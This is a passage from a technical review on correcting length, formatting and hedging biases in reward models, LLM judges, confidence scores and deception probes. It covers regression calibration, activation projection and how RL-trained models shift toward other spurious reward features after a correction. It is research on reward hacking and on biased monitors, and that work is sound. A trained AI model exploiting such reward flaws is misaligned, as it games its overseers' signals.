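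With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers in a later version of the regression. That version, which Arena's *Sentiment Control* also describes, adds emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose after controlling for tone and emoji.

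These votes come from real conversations, so better answers may also be longer or warmer. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to style and subtract it from the score.

Both corrections are still in use. Shinoda and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval in 2026, with GPT-4 Turbo still as judge and baseline. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still includes a style-controlled text ranking in its public data, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists updates in late October 2026. A user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the style-controlled ranking, and a maintainer updated the file. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that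 controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

### Calibrating individual rewards

A leaderboard regression corrects a model's average win rate and needs to know which model wrote each answer. To choose between two responses, a developer needs a correction for each score. The simplest is a fixed penalty per character or token. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the penalty from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

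r(x) = r*(x) + b(L).

To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a straight line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. This technique, called locally weighted regression, lets the penalty per token differ between short and long responses. If r̂(L) is the fitted reward at length L, the corrected difference between two responses is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(L₁) − r̂(L₂)].

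The method needs no preference labels and can process 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models on RewardBench. A variant that subtracts a fixed length penalty before calibrating raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, and the largest drop for any model was about one point. It isn't clear why the extra penalty mattered, since a fitted line should absorb any penalty proportional to length. Calibrating by the number of list items instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

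Huang and colleagues also corrected an LLM judge, using GPT-4's comparisons from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 gives a probability p that one response is better, and they used log(p/(1 − p)) as the difference in reward, so a probability of 0.73 becomes a difference of about 1. They then fitted the difference in reward to the difference in length. The corrected rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as length-controlled AlpacaEval did. The method needs a probability, so it can't correct a judge that only names a winner.

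The method's main assumption is that the true reward doesn't vary with length on average. When longer answers contain more useful content, a full correction removes the credit for that content too.

Suppose a 200-token answer gets a reward of 4.0, a 350-token answer gets 5.0, and the fitted slope is 0.01 points per token. The extra 150 tokens then account for 1.5 points. Subtracting all 1.5 points from the longer answer's reward lowers it to 3.5, so the shorter answer wins by 0.5. If half of the slope reflects real content, the developer should subtract only 0.75 points, and the longer answer still wins by 0.25.

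More generally, if a share k of the slope s reflects real content, the corrected lead is

Δr − (1 − k) · s · ΔL.

In this example, the longer answer should win whenever k is more than a third. The regression can't determine k because its only inputs are rewards and lengths. Huang and colleagues show that a constant multiplier can weaken the correction smoothly, but choosing the right constant requires other evidence, such as correctness labels or rewrites that change only the length.

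Overcorrection occurred in an experiment by Shinoda and colleagues. They separately applied a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and the local regression to two reward models, FsfairX and the 2-billion-parameter GRM. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the richer style in the Easy comparisons and the plainer style in the Hard ones.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
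|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Local regression left GRM with almost no preference for either style but gave FsfairX a clear preference for the plainer one. FsfairX's average accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the correction had done nothing. The problem did not show up on RewardBench either, where the same method raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%.

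A likely cause is that the regression pools responses to all prompts, so differences between prompts can make the fitted slope steeper than the slope among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the fitted length effect then penalises length too heavily. Fitting the slope within prompts would avoid this, but it requires several responses of different lengths to each prompt.

### Length corrections for confidence scores

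The simplest length correction for a confidence score is to divide by the number of tokens, as perplexity does, but this can turn a bias against long answers into a bias against short ones.

In a toy model, suppose an answer has one uncertain decision that adds 2 to its total uncertainty (its negative log-probability), and each token adds 0.05. An answer of n tokens then has a total uncertainty of 2 + 0.05n and an average of 2/n + 0.05 per token.

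| Length | Total uncertainty | Average per token | Total minus 0.05 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 100 tokens | 7 | 0.07 | 2 |

Both answers depend on the same uncertain decision. The long answer looks less reliable when uncertainty is totaled over its tokens, and the short one looks less reliable when it is averaged. Subtracting the uncertainty that ordinary tokens add to the total gives both answers the same uncertainty.

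Vashurin and colleagues do this subtraction with a regression. They fit a straight line that predicts a model's uncertainty from the length of its answer, and keep the part that length doesn't explain. Where quality really does depend on length, they fit a second line that predicts quality and use it to put that part of the trend back:

corrected uncertainty = u − û(L) − q̂(L).

Here u is the original uncertainty, û(L) is the uncertainty expected at length L, and q̂(L) is the expected quality. If longer answers are usually better, a long answer gets lower uncertainty. This is one way to estimate how much of the slope to keep. It needs some quality labels and only works if uncertainty and quality are on comparable scales.

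They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers improves average quality no more than discarding at random, and 1 if it improves it as much as possible. The average gains were:

| Confidence score | Translation | Summaries | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
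| Mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The ranges for translation come from three different quality metrics. Agreement between samples gained little from the correction because it depended least on length. In maths, longer answers were more often wrong. Sequence probability already gives longer answers less confidence, so correcting for length didn't improve it. Perplexity gained more because it had been giving longer answers too much confidence.

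For translation, Vashurin and colleagues used only the first line, reasoning that quality hardly varies with length. Their results only partly support this. The slopes of quality against length were small, but 14 of the 24 reported for Llama 3.1 8B were statistically significant, so the correction may remove a little real information.

The second line can also reintroduce a bias. For summaries, the quality labels came from AlignScore. If AlignScore is biased towards longer summaries, the regression adds that bias to the confidence score. The change would then improve the test results, because the test also uses AlignScore.

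Few comparable tests have been done on probes. Kumar corrected a deception probe's score for next-token uncertainty, but not for length. A developer could correct for length by regressing the probe's score on length using only honest answers, so that the correction doesn't remove a real tendency for deceptive answers to be longer or shorter. This would suit a probe that takes the maximum score over tokens, because its false alarms rise with length.

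### Why a fixed correction doesn't transfer

A correction that works for one signal can make another worse, because their biases may have opposite signs. Subtracting 0.01 points per token fixes a reward model that overvalues each token by that amount, but it triples the bias of one that undervalues each token by 0.005 points. Both kinds of reward model appeared in the GSM8K test. Sequence probability and perplexity, two confidence scores for the same answer, also need opposite corrections.

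The size of the correction doesn't transfer between reward models either. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the rankings unchanged but makes a fixed length penalty a tenth as large relative to the rewards. Huang and colleagues applied the penalty of 0.001 points per character to eight reward models and measured how much each one's win rates varied when chat models were told to be concise or detailed. For Eurus-RM-7B, the variation was 37.8% with the fixed penalty and 11.8% with a correction fitted to its own scores.

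Even for a single reward model, the effect of a penalty depends on the data. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so the penalty changes more verdicts on AlpacaEval.

A single slope may not describe the bias. As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B penalised shortened answers much more than it rewarded lengthened ones. Formatting biases also differ in direction, since FsfairX gives higher scores for bold text and lower scores for exclamation marks.

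Developers could use matched pairs to find the right correction for each signal, but some signals can't be tested cleanly this way. A reward model or judge can score any rewritten answer. But a padded answer is text the model didn't choose to write, so its token probabilities reflect the unfamiliar wording as well as the length. Similarly, a rewritten lie may not produce the same activations in a deception probe's input as a lie the model told unprompted. For these signals, developers have to compare answers that the model wrote itself and that happen to differ in length, and these are more likely to differ in other ways too.

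A developer can reuse the procedure, though not the numbers, by refitting the correction for each signal on responses like those it will score. The developer can then test the correction on pairs where the better answer has the cue and on pairs where the worse answer has it. Testing both cases catches overcorrection on those responses, but Lamparth and colleagues found that a correction can still fail once a model is trained against the corrected score.

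## Removing a feature from the activations

To correct a finished score for length, a developer has to estimate how much each extra word adds to it. A developer who can edit the model's activations can instead find the direction in which they move when a response gets longer, and remove that direction before the model computes the score.

### Projection in two dimensions

Fein and colleagues find the direction by averaging the activations of padded answers, subtracting the average for the concise originals, and scaling the difference to length 1. The result is the difference-of-means direction, p. If the padded answers average (5, 4) and the concise ones (3, 4), the difference is (2, 0) and p is (1, 0).

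The product p·h measures how far an activation h extends along p. Projection subtracts that amount of p, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Suppose an answer has h = (3, 4) and the reward layer has weights w = (0.6, 0.8). The reward is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. With α = 1, projection changes h to (0, 4) and the reward falls to 3.2. The fall itself is harmless, because a padded version of the answer with h = (5, 4) falls from 6.2 to the same 3.2. Padding therefore no longer affects the reward.

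But projection removes everything that lies along p, including information about quality. A second answer at (4, 3.5) originally scores higher than the first, 5.2 to 5.0, but after projection it scores lower, 2.8 to 3.2. The new ranking is right if the second answer's extra unit along p came from padding, but not if it came from a useful explanation, because projection has then removed what made the answer better.

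When the reward layer is linear, projection is equivalent to subtracting α(w·p)(p·h) from the reward. It acts as a length penalty that uses the model's internal measure of length instead of a word count. The sign of w·p determines whether projection lowers or raises the rewards of long answers, so unlike a fixed penalty per word, it shrinks a bias in either direction.

### Repeated projection and LEACE

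Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to distinguish long answers from short ones and projects out the direction of the classifier's weights. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance. Each round may also remove useful information.

Linear removal of a feature is complete when no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, a single difference-of-means projection with α = 1 makes the two averages equal, so it completes the removal on the data used to fit it. The same result explains why Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning probe did no better than guessing after their regression.

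Activations can still carry information about length when long and short answers have the same average. If long answers lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and short ones at −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but a nonlinear classifier could separate them. A linear reward layer can't use that difference, but later layers of a network could, which matters when a developer edits an earlier layer.

Many edits satisfy the condition, and the method called LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least:

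r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that vary with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second coordinate tracks correctness, and the first rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of the second. An answer one unit higher on the second coordinate then scores 1.1 points more on average, with 0.8 coming directly from that coordinate and 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) through the first. Plain projection keeps only the 0.8. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, which keeps all 1.1. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent when the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations.

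Another method, SPLINCE, also requires the edited activations to keep their covariance with the task, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains. A developer could use it to remove length while preserving correctness. But no linear edit can do both if the activations' covariance with length points in exactly the same direction as their covariance with correctness.

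### Length and hedging in reward models

Fein and colleagues used plain projection, so their results may understate what a linear edit can achieve. They estimated the length direction from GSM8K answers and edited the last token's activation just before the reward layer. The gap is again verbose accuracy minus concise accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Concise accuracy after | Verbose accuracy after |
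|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

The same procedure reduced DeBERTa's bias toward long answers and the other models' bias against them, although Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. AllenAI-Llama-8B improved most, by 19.3 points on verbose answers. DeBERTa's gap closed because its accuracy on verbose answers fell to about chance, and its accuracy on concise answers was already that low.

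The direction came only from school maths, but removing it also changed rewards on the broader RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the other four models, the correlation rose slightly, most for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues consider this the right outcome for models that had penalised padding. But AllenAI-Llama-8B strongly favoured the richer style on RM-Bench, and higher rewards for long responses could make that bias worse.

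Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this non-inferior to the original, using a margin of five percentage points. That margin is lenient, since about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, while the two larger Skywork models lost no accuracy.

Projection worked better on hedging. The penalty for hedging a correct answer averaged 22.6 points before projection. After it, the penalty was at most 1.8 points for any model, and two models did slightly better with the hedge. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored 26.5% of hedged correct answers above direct wrong ones before projection and 68.1% afterwards.

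Removing the blanket preference for directness also made the model's choice between direct and hedged answers a better indicator of whether it had ranked the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of the correct answer 98.8% of the time when its ranking was correct and 87.2% when it wasn't. After projection these figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so the model now preferred the hedged version in most cases where its ranking was wrong. On maths questions the two figures were much closer, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

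The hedging direction seems to capture more than the single phrase the researchers used to find it. Projecting out this direction changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

Removing a feature can also change the scale of the rewards, so developers who train on raw rewards should check it. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average reward gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2, but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

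### Choosing among samples

For the best-of-N test, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 807 GSM8K questions that they had not used to fit the direction. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy across the five reward models from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four averaged 69.4% both before and after. Their rewards already had little correlation with length among ordinary answers, so there was little length bias to remove.

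Projection at least lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy only from 71.5% to 71.3%, whereas Huang and colleagues' pooled regression lowered it to 67.9%.

For the open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval, the researchers fitted new directions by comparing the two longest of 64 responses to each prompt with the two shortest. This doesn't hold quality constant, so the directions may include any other difference between long and short responses. In length-controlled comparisons, responses chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it for four reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but their win rate was only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Both tests select from a fixed pool of responses, which is less demanding than the optimisation Lamparth and colleagues used to re-evaluate the method.

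### Editing neurons instead of a direction

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt, and set each one to its median value. These neurons make up under 2% of the total.

The edit reversed FsfairX's ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves, with the short correct answer now scoring −3.06 and the long wrong one −3.13. It had little effect on benchmark results. On RewardBench, FsfairX's length gap stayed at 17.2 points. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX and rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM.

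The researchers credit the method with avoiding the trade-offs of length penalties, but FsfairX more likely avoided them because the edit changed very little. The tuning procedure selected about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX and 21,000 in GRM, which may explain why GRM responded more. The researchers chose the neurons using ordinary responses that varied in quality, so some neurons may also carry information about quality.

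### How strong the projection should be

The best value of α differs between reward models. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version got the highest reward. They then measured how well that choice correlated with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on the questions it gets right. The researchers projected out the directions for the confidence statements at three strengths:

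| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for both Qwen models but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. The Llama models' preference for confident statements evidently contained information about correctness, and full projection removed it along with the bias. With half-strength projection, AllenAI-Llama-8B improved and Skywork-Llama-8B stayed the same within the margin of error.

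A strength above 1 reverses the feature instead of removing it. In the two-dimensional example, α = 1.5 moves h from (3, 4) to (−1.5, 4), and padding then lowers the reward. At α = 1.5, the correlation almost vanished for every model that had one. A developer therefore needs labelled examples to choose α and a separate set to test the choice.

### Agreement and house style

Projection did not seem to fix two of the biases Fein and colleagues tested. One was agreement with the user. They added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is 12" to the prompt, and projected out the direction separating responses that agreed from responses that didn't. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell in 17 of 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, but correct suggestions also became less helpful in 18.

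On a set of reasoning tasks, for example, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions on questions it could otherwise answer 36.5% of the time before removing the feature and 16.0% after. Correct suggestions on questions it otherwise got wrong helped 57.0% of the time before and 16.8% after. In maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often, and the rate at which correct ones helped fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

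The likely reason is that the model's agreement with a user looks much the same in the activations whether the user is right or wrong. A linear classifier used to tell the two cases apart had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77. Projecting out agreement therefore removes correct agreement along with mistaken agreement.

The other bias is the tendency to reward text typical of particular language models, and the evidence that it resists removal is weaker. A linear classifier separated the styles with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and one round of INLP lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62. This looks more like the result for length, where AUROC fell from at least 0.84 to between 0.51 and 0.77. Fein and colleagues argue that the style signal is entangled with content and comes from several sources that depend on the prompt. That is plausible, but a direct test would project out a style direction and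 measure the correlation between style and reward again.

The number of INLP rounds also doesn't reliably predict whether difference-of-means projection will work. INLP removes a classifier's direction, which needn't be the difference between the averages. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, length could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 after one round, yet difference-of-means projection closed most of the length gap.

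### Directions inside a judge

Xu and colleagues looked for similar directions in LLM judges. For each answer, they compared the judge's last-token activation before and after adding a cue, and kept the pairs where the cue moved the score at least two points the expected way. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction explained 39% to 47% of the variation in these activation shifts, depending on the cue, and five directions explained 84% to 89%. The researchers estimated that three to five directions matter for each type of bias, so projecting out only one could leave much of the shift in place.

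They then steered the judge by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations, h′ = h + αv. Adding the direction of an adverse cue while the judge scored clean answers lowered the scores, although the text stayed the same. The table gives the distance between the score distributions before and after steering, measured as the average number of points that scores would have to move to turn one into the other.

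| Adverse cue | Cue's own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Note about the author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claims marked as unsupported | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shorter wording | 1.46 | Not tested | 0.19 |
| Note about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's direction changed scores six to eleven times as much as random directions of the same size. This is good evidence that activity along the direction can bias scores. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the judge's scores normally become biased this way.

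The directions of other cues had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the directions for different biases partly overlap. The overlap may be larger for the citation cue than it appears in the table, because the 1.62 comes from a classifier's direction, while the swapped directions came from principal component analysis (PCA). The citation cue's own PCA direction moved scores by only 0.84 at its best layer.

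The cues' shared component could simply be a tendency to give low scores. The researchers selected pairs by how far the score moved, so any direction that marks an answer as poor would appear in all of them. Removing such a direction would also remove the judge's information about quality. A useful control would be to steer with a direction taken from answers that really are worse and see whether it has the same effect.

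Steering in the opposite direction partly repaired biased scores. For three adverse cues, none of which was length or tone, it closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores, or 45% to 54% on answers not used in the fitting. Having a language model rewrite the text to neutralise the cue closed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

Xu and colleagues describe steering only as a test of causation, and these repairs don't amount to a debiasing method. They steered answers they already knew a cue had affected. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting (2, 0) from every activation lowers every reward by 1.2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Steering can fix a comparison only if the developer knows which answers to steer, whereas projection treats every answer alike and removes the differences between them along p. The researchers name LEACE as a natural alternative but did not try it.

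The directions are more immediately useful for detecting unreliable scores. Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each activation's position along the bias directions at every layer, to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in training, and between 0.80 and 0.83 for other choices of benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text, reached 0.62. A more complex classifier did better than the logistic regression on the training benchmarks but reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

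The new benchmarks contained the same seven kinds of cue as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the predictor would detect other kinds. For these seven, a developer could use the predictor to send doubtful verdicts to a second judge or a person without changing any activations.

### Using one signal's direction to correct another

A direction found in one model doesn't directly apply to another, because the two models may have activations of different sizes and use their coordinates differently. Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of three judges on a shared set of questions, then compared the judges' directions for three cues. The cosine similarity between the judges' directions was 0.47 to 0.62, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

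Cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 are well above chance but too low for a good correction. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with the right one is c removes only a fraction c² of the activation's component along the right one, which here is 22% to 38%. The researchers expect a correction taken from another judge to work less well, but they did not test this.

None of these studies takes a direction from one kind of signal, such as a judge, and tests it in another, such as a reward model. This test would be fairly simple when both use the same base model. Skywork-Llama-8B and one of Xu and colleagues' judges both build on Llama 3.1 8B, so their activations have the same size. A developer could remove the judge's length direction from the reward model, rerun the GSM8K test, and compare the result with those from removing a random direction and the reward model's own length direction.

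There is no direct evidence yet on removing length, formatting or tone from activation probes or confidence estimates in this way. The nearest result for probes comes from work that kept only the directions an LLM judge expected to transfer. This improved deception detection, but the work did not measure any particular surface feature. The arithmetic would be the same for a linear probe as for a linear reward layer. Removing the length direction is riskier, however, if deceptive answers in the training data are also longer, because that direction may then contain much of what the probe uses to detect deception.

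A confidence classifier trained on activations could be corrected in the same way as a probe. Confidence scores based on token probabilities are harder to correct because editing the activations also changes the probabilities of the answer's words. Agreement between samples is measured across many separate responses, so there is no single activation to edit.

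## Checking that a correction survives optimisation

Training against a corrected signal is a harder test of the correction than best-of-N sampling, because training changes the model and therefore its responses. A correction that works on the old responses may not work on the new ones.

Lamparth and colleagues study the gap between the audit distribution, on which a developer tests a correction, and the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the trained model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) produces after optimisation. A correction can look perfect on the audit distribution and still do harm on the policy-induced one. They call one such failure reward bias substitution, where removing one bias leads the trained model to exploit another.

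### How removing one bias can release another

Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how much their response probabilities differ. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the starting model. The model that maximises this objective is

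π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

At β = 0.5, for example, a two-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e⁴, or about 55.

This reweighting also changes features that the reward model ignores, if they tend to accompany features that it rewards. Suppose the features of the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights g. Optimisation then leaves their spread unchanged and shifts their averages by

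Σg/β.

Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.6 because the starting model hedges more in its longer answers. A developer then removes the length weight.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original, g = (1, 0.5) | (1 − 0.3)/β = +0.7/β | (−0.6 + 0.5)/β = −0.1/β |
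| Length weight removed, g = (0, 0.5) | −0.3/β | +0.5/β |

Before the correction, two biases almost cancelled out. The reward for confidence pushed the trained model towards confident answers, while the reward for length pushed it towards long answers, which contained more hedging. Removing the length weight leaves nothing to offset the preference for confidence. The weight on confidence is 0.5 both before and after, so an audit that measured it would find no change. Length falls by 0.3/β, even though the reward no longer depends on it, because the confident answers tend to be short.

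In general, if length and another feature both have a variance of 1, and a developer removes a length weight of a, the other feature's average changes by −ρa/β, where ρ is its correlation with length in the starting model's responses. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, removing the length weight in this example lowers average quality by 0.3/β.

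Real reward models aren't linear and real features aren't Gaussian, so the example shows how substitution can happen and not how often it does.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. They check how the true reward (the quality the developer wants) changes, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

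| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, the answers improve on average, but the model also becomes worse in some way, such as more overconfident. This outcome is the easiest to mistake for full success because the average improvement is real.

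The outcome can also depend on the audit set, which the developer uses to estimate how much to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues work through an example in which the reward depends on a response's deviation from average length and on the square of that deviation. With the same reward model and starting model, the estimated length weight is 1.0 when the audit responses are of average length and −1.4 when they are much shorter. Subtracting the negative weight adds a bonus for length. Length is weakly correlated with quality in this example, so the first correction lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

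### What an audit can establish

Their main theorem is that no score calculated on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the audit includes the true quality of every response.

The proof constructs four starting models that differ only in how length, confidence and quality correlate in their own responses. The reward model adds up these three features, each with a weight of 1, while the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the developer removes the length weight. The changes below are in units of 1/β.

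| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same result in all four rows because they share the same reward model, correction, true reward and audit responses. The theorem applies to both RewardBench and RM-Bench, and would still apply if they included more prompts or more kinds of bias.

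The table differs from the published proof only in the correlation between length and confidence in models B and C, which is +0.5 in the proof. With that value, confidence falls by 0.5 instead of rising, but the outcomes have the same names because the definitions count a change in either direction. A correction that lowered quality while making the model less overconfident would therefore count as bias substitution. That is a strange use of the term, and a good reason to report the direction of each change along with the label.

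The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that audits are usually misleading, and the evidence on that is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models to train chat models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chat models. The chat models performed significantly worse when they came from a different family than the reward model, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. This fits the theorem, in which the outcome depends on the starting model.

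*R-Align* (2026) also found that accuracy on benchmark labels only weakly predicted results after training. But a score that considered both the reward model's verdicts and its written reasons correlated at 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. So an audit can be a useful predictor, at least across the reward models in that comparison.

The proof also assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can estimate both trained models' averages without training either, by weighting each response by exp(r/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes, because it then depends on a handful of samples.

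A second theorem shows that the responses of both trained models, their true rewards and a list of the spurious features are enough for a developer to always assign the right outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use only those quantities. The true rewards and the list are hard to obtain because preference data doesn't fully identify either. The result doesn't depend on how the developer made the correction, so it also covers corrections made with new training data or methods such as Direct Preference Optimization.

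Both theorems apply to any numerical score used as a reward, including an LLM judge's grades. A deception probe or a confidence estimate becomes a reward once a developer uses it to train a model. A probe used only for monitoring doesn't put the same optimisation pressure on the model.

Audits based on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as dividing β by that constant. Removing the hedging direction shrank one Skywork model's reward gaps to about a quarter of their size, so training with the same β would have been roughly like training on the original rewards with a β four times as large. The trained model would have stayed closer to its starting point, and a developer could have mistaken the smaller change for the removal of a bias. Some training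 methods rescale rewards in each batch, which changes the effective β again.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B using GRPO, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of the response. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four 600-step runs for each value.

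| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. But the model also became more confident, its confidence predicted less well whether it was right (measured by AUROC), and it answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. The runs without a penalty matched the original model on confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

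It is less clear whether "substitution" is the best name for the damage. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 0.04. Much of the lost accuracy could be due to ordinary overcorrection, for example if the model had too little room to work towards an answer. Under the definitions, the damage counts as substitution if confidence changes reliably, however little that change contributes to the harm.

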